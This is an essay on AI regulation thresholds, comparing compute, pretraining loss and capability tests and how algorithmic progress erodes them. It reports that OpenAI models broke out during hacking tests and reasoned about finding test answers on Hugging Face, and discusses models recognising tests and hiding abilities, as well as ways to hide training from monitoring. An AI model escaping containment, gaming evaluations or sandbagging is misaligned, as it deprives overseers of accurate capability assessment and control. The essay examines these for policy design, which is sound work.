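Lower is better for both perplexity and loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He argues that the intelligence AI developers harness comes mostly from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, so the quality of those predictions is what to track. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, using perplexity together with other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

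This was a proposal for agreements between companies, but a legislature could use the same measure for a tier. Its advantage over compute is that when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the loss falls even if the number of operations stays the same, so efficiency gains can't keep the better model out of the tier. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made roughly this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

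Pachocki also published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the same text from the company's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

These numbers are small for a legal cut-off. An error of 0.01 equals about three weeks of progress at the current pace, and would have equalled more than five months at the earlier pace. Errors of that size are plausible. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the company changed its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison.

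Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan showed how much this matters with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's capability scores, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

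| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The losses of the first three models differ by about 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out. A cut-off at 0.88 would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which was clearly more capable. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

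The scores come from Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch AI index, which mostly uses Anthropic's own benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with the public ECI. But public evidence supports the same conclusion. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, although they were released almost three years apart. A statutory loss threshold set to cover GPT-5.2 would also have covered GPT-4.

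Developers could also game a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but subtler versions probably exist. To catch those, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or to train the model to predict several tokens at once.

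Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They might pretrain smaller models and train them more afterwards, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. This matters more when the duties are heavier. Developers would have a strong reason to rearrange their training if exceeding the limit meant stopping work, but few would redesign a model just to avoid publishing a report.

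Kaplan notes that while a limit holds, companies could find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues add that these unused methods would build up, so a company that broke the limit could advance very quickly. This worry also doesn't apply to a tier that requires only disclosure, because companies can use new methods as they find them.

Pachocki had already conceded several problems, including that the proposal leaves out post-training and that laboratories are hard to compare because they currently measure loss on different data and in different units. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared test set. They support the proposal overall as one part of a larger system.

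A third concession, more serious for a legislature, is that a loss figure isn't tied to any particular ability. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. The regulator would have to test models to find out, as it does with compute.

### How fast a line on loss would go out of date

Better pretraining can't loosen a line on loss, but better post-training can. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how quickly this happens. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and measured how well each one's base model predicted text. A base model is the version that exists after pretraining. The text was newer than anything the models had trained on, and the results allowed for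 differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a linear equation:

ECI = a + b × (loss) + c × (release date)

The constant c is the number of points models gain each year when pretraining loss stays the same. Its estimated value is 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with the same pretraining loss improved about half as fast (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%).

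A loss threshold would therefore also go out of date, but more slowly. If a regulator set it where models score 10 points below the dangerous level, and scores rose 6.9 points a year, permitted models would reach that level after about 17 months, or 13 to 25 months across the interval for that rate. A compute threshold with the same 10-point margin would last less time if pretraining also improved, because models trained with a fixed amount of compute would benefit from both kinds of progress.

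The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, a good fit for one so simple. Ivanov got much the same result with web pages and with a mixed collection as with code, which counters one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that recent models look better because developers train them on more code.

As Ivanov says, the estimate is much less certain to hold for the leading closed models. The 19 models came from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. If a law discouraged that, developers would put more effort into post-training, and capability at a fixed loss could rise faster than 52%. This matters less for a tier with light duties, where 52% is a fair working figure.

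I don't think loss is good enough to replace compute as a legal threshold, mainly because of o3. But it would be very useful as an extra figure that developers report confidentially. A model with unusually low loss for its compute has probably benefited from a better pretraining method, and the regulator could test it even if it falls below the compute threshold.

### Weaknesses of tests as a legal trigger

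Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three assess what a finished model can do, which is closer than loss to what legislatures care about. But they have the same problems as any legal duty that depends on a test.

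Basic security duties should begin when a model crosses the compute threshold, or when its developers expect it to, rather than after capability tests. Heim and Koessler exclude these tests as a first filter because a regulator needs something it can measure early and easily. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke out while the company was testing how well they could hack, so a law that required strict security only after a model had failed such a test would have taken effect too late.

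The result also depends on how hard the testers try. They can give a model more time to reason, let it use tools, disable its refusals of dangerous requests or train it further on the task. Each can reveal abilities that a quick test misses, and the post-training gains described earlier show how large the difference can be. Ho and colleagues list evaluation method among the factors that can change a model's estimated capability. A company that tests its own model has a reason to stop early, because finding more capability could put the model in a stricter tier.

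A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a model gives real help with a pathogen even once, it has the ability, but if it gives none, the testers may have failed to bring the ability out. If each test of a dangerous model detects the danger 80% of the time, the chance of finding all six dangerous models in the invented table is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Having a second team test each model independently would raise that to 78%, but two teams using similar methods will tend to miss the same things, so the real improvement would be smaller.

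The law can reduce this problem by requiring that testers get, at a minimum, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, generous reasoning time, the tools an attacker would have, and permission to train the model further. Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to check results on models that outsiders can't access. These auditors could start before release, which would also help with late testing.

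A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's models evidently did, since they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Such a model could hide an ability or behave more carefully than in ordinary use. More reasoning time doesn't solve this, because a model can use the time to work out what the testers want. Further training on the dangerous task rewards the model for showing what it can do, so it may help. Testers can also make the task look like everyday work, although this gets harder as models improve.

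METR's experience suggests that measurement as a whole is becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that help with AI research, one of the three things Kaplan wants to measure, are becoming harder to measure.

Many tests will therefore be inconclusive, so the law needs a rule for those cases. If a model is above the compute threshold, its developer's duties should stay in place until a test that meets the minimum conditions clears the model. This gives a developer that wants to leave the tier a reason to cooperate with the testers. If a model is below the threshold and the regulator picked it because of a high ECI score or an unusually low loss, an unclear result should lead to a second, more thorough test and a temporary duty to report incidents. The regulator can hold off on imposing heavier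 duties until a test result is positive.

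## How low a compute threshold can go

Each time an audit finds a dangerous model below the threshold, the regulator has a reason to lower it. If algorithms keep improving, a threshold based on danger will eventually cover training runs that a small company, and later a single person, can afford.

### From operations to chips and days

A data-centre chip such as NVIDIA's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly 40% of its top speed. A thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^17 a second, so a run of 10^25 operations takes them 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

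| Training run (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in six months | Rough rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 8 years | 16,000 | $30–140 million |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 1,600 | $3–14 million |
| 10^24 | 29 days | 160 | $300,000–1.4 million |
| 10^23 | 3 days | 16 | $30,000–140,000 |
| 10^22 | 7 hours | 2 | $3,000–14,000 |

The lower costs are based on Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 estimate, updated to reflect cheaper chips. The higher ones assume each chip rents for $2 an hour. They may be closer to what a developer pays now because, according to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Buying chips costs more upfront than renting, since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and 16 cost several hundred thousand.

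The number of organisations that could afford each run is harder to estimate. Counts of existing models give only a rough idea, since one company may train several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the number of models trained with more than 10^24 operations at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 above 10^23 that year. Most university departments and many individuals can afford a run at 10^23.

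A danger-based threshold of 10^25 today would fall to 10^24 in about two years at g = 3, to 10^23 in just over four and to 10^22 in just over six. At g = 10, each tenfold drop would take one year.

### A tier full of harmless models

A falling threshold is based on what developers with the most efficient methods can do, and most developers lag behind them. At g = 3, a developer using two-year-old methods needs nine times as much compute for the same result. If the threshold is 10^23, a model it trains with 5 × 10^23 operations falls in the tier without having the dangerous ability. Other models in the tier would be unrelated to the danger. One of the European Commission's examples, an image generator, took about 10^23 operations to train.

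Ansari cites research by Puri showing that models well below current thresholds can pose significant risks. But the same research shows that lowering the thresholds enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. This disruption matters most when the thresholds trigger heavy duties, since a yearly independent audit could cost a university group more than its training run.

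### The largest run that nobody would notice

The other limit concerns enforcement. Let n be the number of chips in the largest cluster that nobody monitors, r the useful operations each chip performs per second, and t the time a developer is willing to wait. The largest training run that the developer could hide is then:

F = n × r × t

A regulator can't enforce a threshold on a developer who wants to hide if the threshold is below the amount of compute a hidden cluster can reach. If monitoring covers only clusters of more than 1,000 chips, a hidden cluster running for a year can reach 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Monitoring every cluster of more than 16 chips lowers that limit to 2 × 10^23.

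Better chips raise r, and therefore F, without changing how many operations a capability needs. The enforceable minimum therefore rises while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls as algorithms improve, just as the two bounds on export limits moved towards each other in the 1990s. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 operations today and chips become 1.4 times faster each year. Even if every cluster above 16 chips were monitored, a developer could secretly train a model with that capability a little over four years from now at g = 3, or a little over two at g = 10.

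Proposals for international agreements set these limits at widely different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. The four that give numbers would prohibit training above a level between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and three of them would require licensing or monitoring from a lower level, between 10^22 and 10^25. One proposal would require licensing or monitoring of training runs above 10^25 operations and of clusters that can perform more than 10^18 operations a second. With about 1,000 H100s, a cluster would be just under that speed, and a developer could use it to reach 10^25 operations in 290 days without the cluster being monitored.

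The draft treaty is the strictest of the four on training. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring from 10^22. It estimates that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 in about a week, but this assumes the chips run at roughly full speed. At the rate used here, they would need 18 days. Models trained at 10^22 have so far appeared harmless, though the draft acknowledges that further research could change this.

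Sixteen chips are too few to track easily. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, enough for 125,000 clusters of that size. Developers may also be able to combine clusters. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that the machines in one run exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Someone who rents computing power could instead divide a run among several cloud companies. In one theoretical example, a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations is split into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

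### When compute-based governance would fail

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines where this leads, assuming a much stricter regime than any of the four current laws. In this regime, which is based on the draft treaty, governments prohibit training above a threshold and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres. They also track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and let other countries check that they comply.

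The regime works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models trained below the threshold stay harmless. Algorithmic progress threatens both conditions. Governments can lower the threshold to cover dangerous models trained below it, but they can't easily respond once such models need only a small, unmonitored cluster. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The paper classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

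That example is still years away. If a consumer chip performs 10^14 useful operations a second, it can do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only that many in nine to ten years at g = 3, or in four and a half at g = 10. Both estimates rely on extending current trends much further than the evidence supports. Enforcement would fail well before then, when a few dozen chips were enough.

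Ansari similarly concludes, from the engineering side, that rules tied only to training compute will need constant adjustment and must eventually be supplemented by tests of what models can do. Better monitoring may also arrive too late. The taxonomy includes one estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. At g = 3, the compute needed for a capability would fall from 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^23 in five and a half years, or to 1.5 × 10^22 in eight.

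California, New York and Illinois don't face this problem yet, because their laws rely on companies to report honestly. *The Closing Window* notes that comprehensive monitoring may not suit rules based mainly on liability or reporting. If those states kept lowering their thresholds, they would reach the first limit, covering too many harmless models, long before the second.

### Capabilities that may keep needing large runs

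All these dates assume that efficiency improves as fast for small runs as for large ones. It may not, since much of the measured gain appears only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some innovations make small runs worse.

If that pattern holds generally, the compute needed for a dangerous capability will fall more and more slowly. Suppose it falls threefold a year above 10^24 operations but only 1.5-fold a year below. Falling from 10^24 to 10^23 would then take almost six years, instead of about two at the faster rate, and some capabilities might always need more than 10^23 operations.

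This is a good reason not to assume a threshold must keep falling forever, but it applies mainly to models trained from scratch. A developer who starts with a strong open-weight model, or distils one, benefits from someone else's large training run. The draft treaty therefore also prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Many of these models are free to download, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they may be able to prevent large modifications.

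### Exempting small developers

The easiest response to a tier full of harmless models is to add a test of developer size, as the three states have done for their heavier duties. A threshold of 10^24 or even 10^23 then places little burden on universities and start-ups, which answers Sacks's objection about small companies.

A revenue test has the drawback of exempting dangerous models from small developers. When a training run costs $100,000, the people most likely to misuse the result won't have $500 million in yearly revenue. The test also misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Yearly spending on compute would be a better measure of size. Anthropic's computing bill, including infrastructure, was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a cutoff could be far above what start-ups spend and still cover the leading companies.

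Some duties don't need the exemption. A duty to report serious incidents puts no burden on a developer until an incident happens, so a legislature could apply it to everyone above the threshold and reserve audits and safety frameworks for large developers.

### Limiting the spread of better algorithms

Governments could instead try to slow the fall itself. *The Closing Window* argues that restraining AI development for more than a few months would require some limits on AI research, ideally only on work that raises general capabilities. Inspectors could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier now, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers can move abroad, and governments may refuse to open classified laboratories to inspectors. If AI systems take over the research,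 tracking people will achieve much less.

Limiting researchers' computing power would not be enough on its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and suggests combining them with other tools, such as legal frameworks. According to the paper, such caps would also delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

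*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for how companies divide their compute. A company might have to spend at least 70% on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. An alternative rule would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Outside auditors would need deep access to check either rule, so both suit a handful of large companies better than hundreds of small ones.

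A milder policy would let the research continue but keep its results from spreading. If secrecy slowed the fall in the compute followers need from tenfold to threefold a year, that compute would take more than four years to drop from 10^25 to 10^23, instead of two. Companies already have commercial reasons for secrecy, but it makes oversight harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it might help other developers. A regulator would need to see such evidence in confidence, because it can't set a threshold based on danger without knowing how efficient the best methods are.

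The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make algorithmic advances public. According to the commenter backslashN, the reasoning was that publication is safe as long as governments monitor every cluster big enough to use the advances. That monitoring is harder to rely on given Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. Another commenter in the same thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If matching Anthropic's Fable 5 still takes 10^26 operations, a secret project would need about 16,000 chips for six months, which is hard to hide. Publishing better methods would reduce the number of chips that any project needs, including a secret one.

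### Controlling use and strengthening defences

Once small developers can train dangerous models, a government can still try to control how people use those models, but this is harder than controlling training. *The Closing Window* points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone.

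In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The estimate covers only running a finished model, so it doesn't show that people can train one at home.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that having regulators look for the heavy computation that capable models use when they answer would fail in the same way as a training threshold, because more efficient models will do the same work with less computation. Inspecting what customers do would avoid that problem but expose private and commercial information.

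Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's activities are, and the law might, for example, require less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Better algorithms could not make such a limit obsolete. But the estimates would be subjective, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this would leave the system more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government.

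Stronger defences don't require the government to find every developer or user. But they cost money across society, and they work poorly where attackers have a natural advantage, as with some biological weapons. They also have to keep pace with models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Software makers can protect people against this by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which helps regardless of who trained the attacker's model or how much compute they used.
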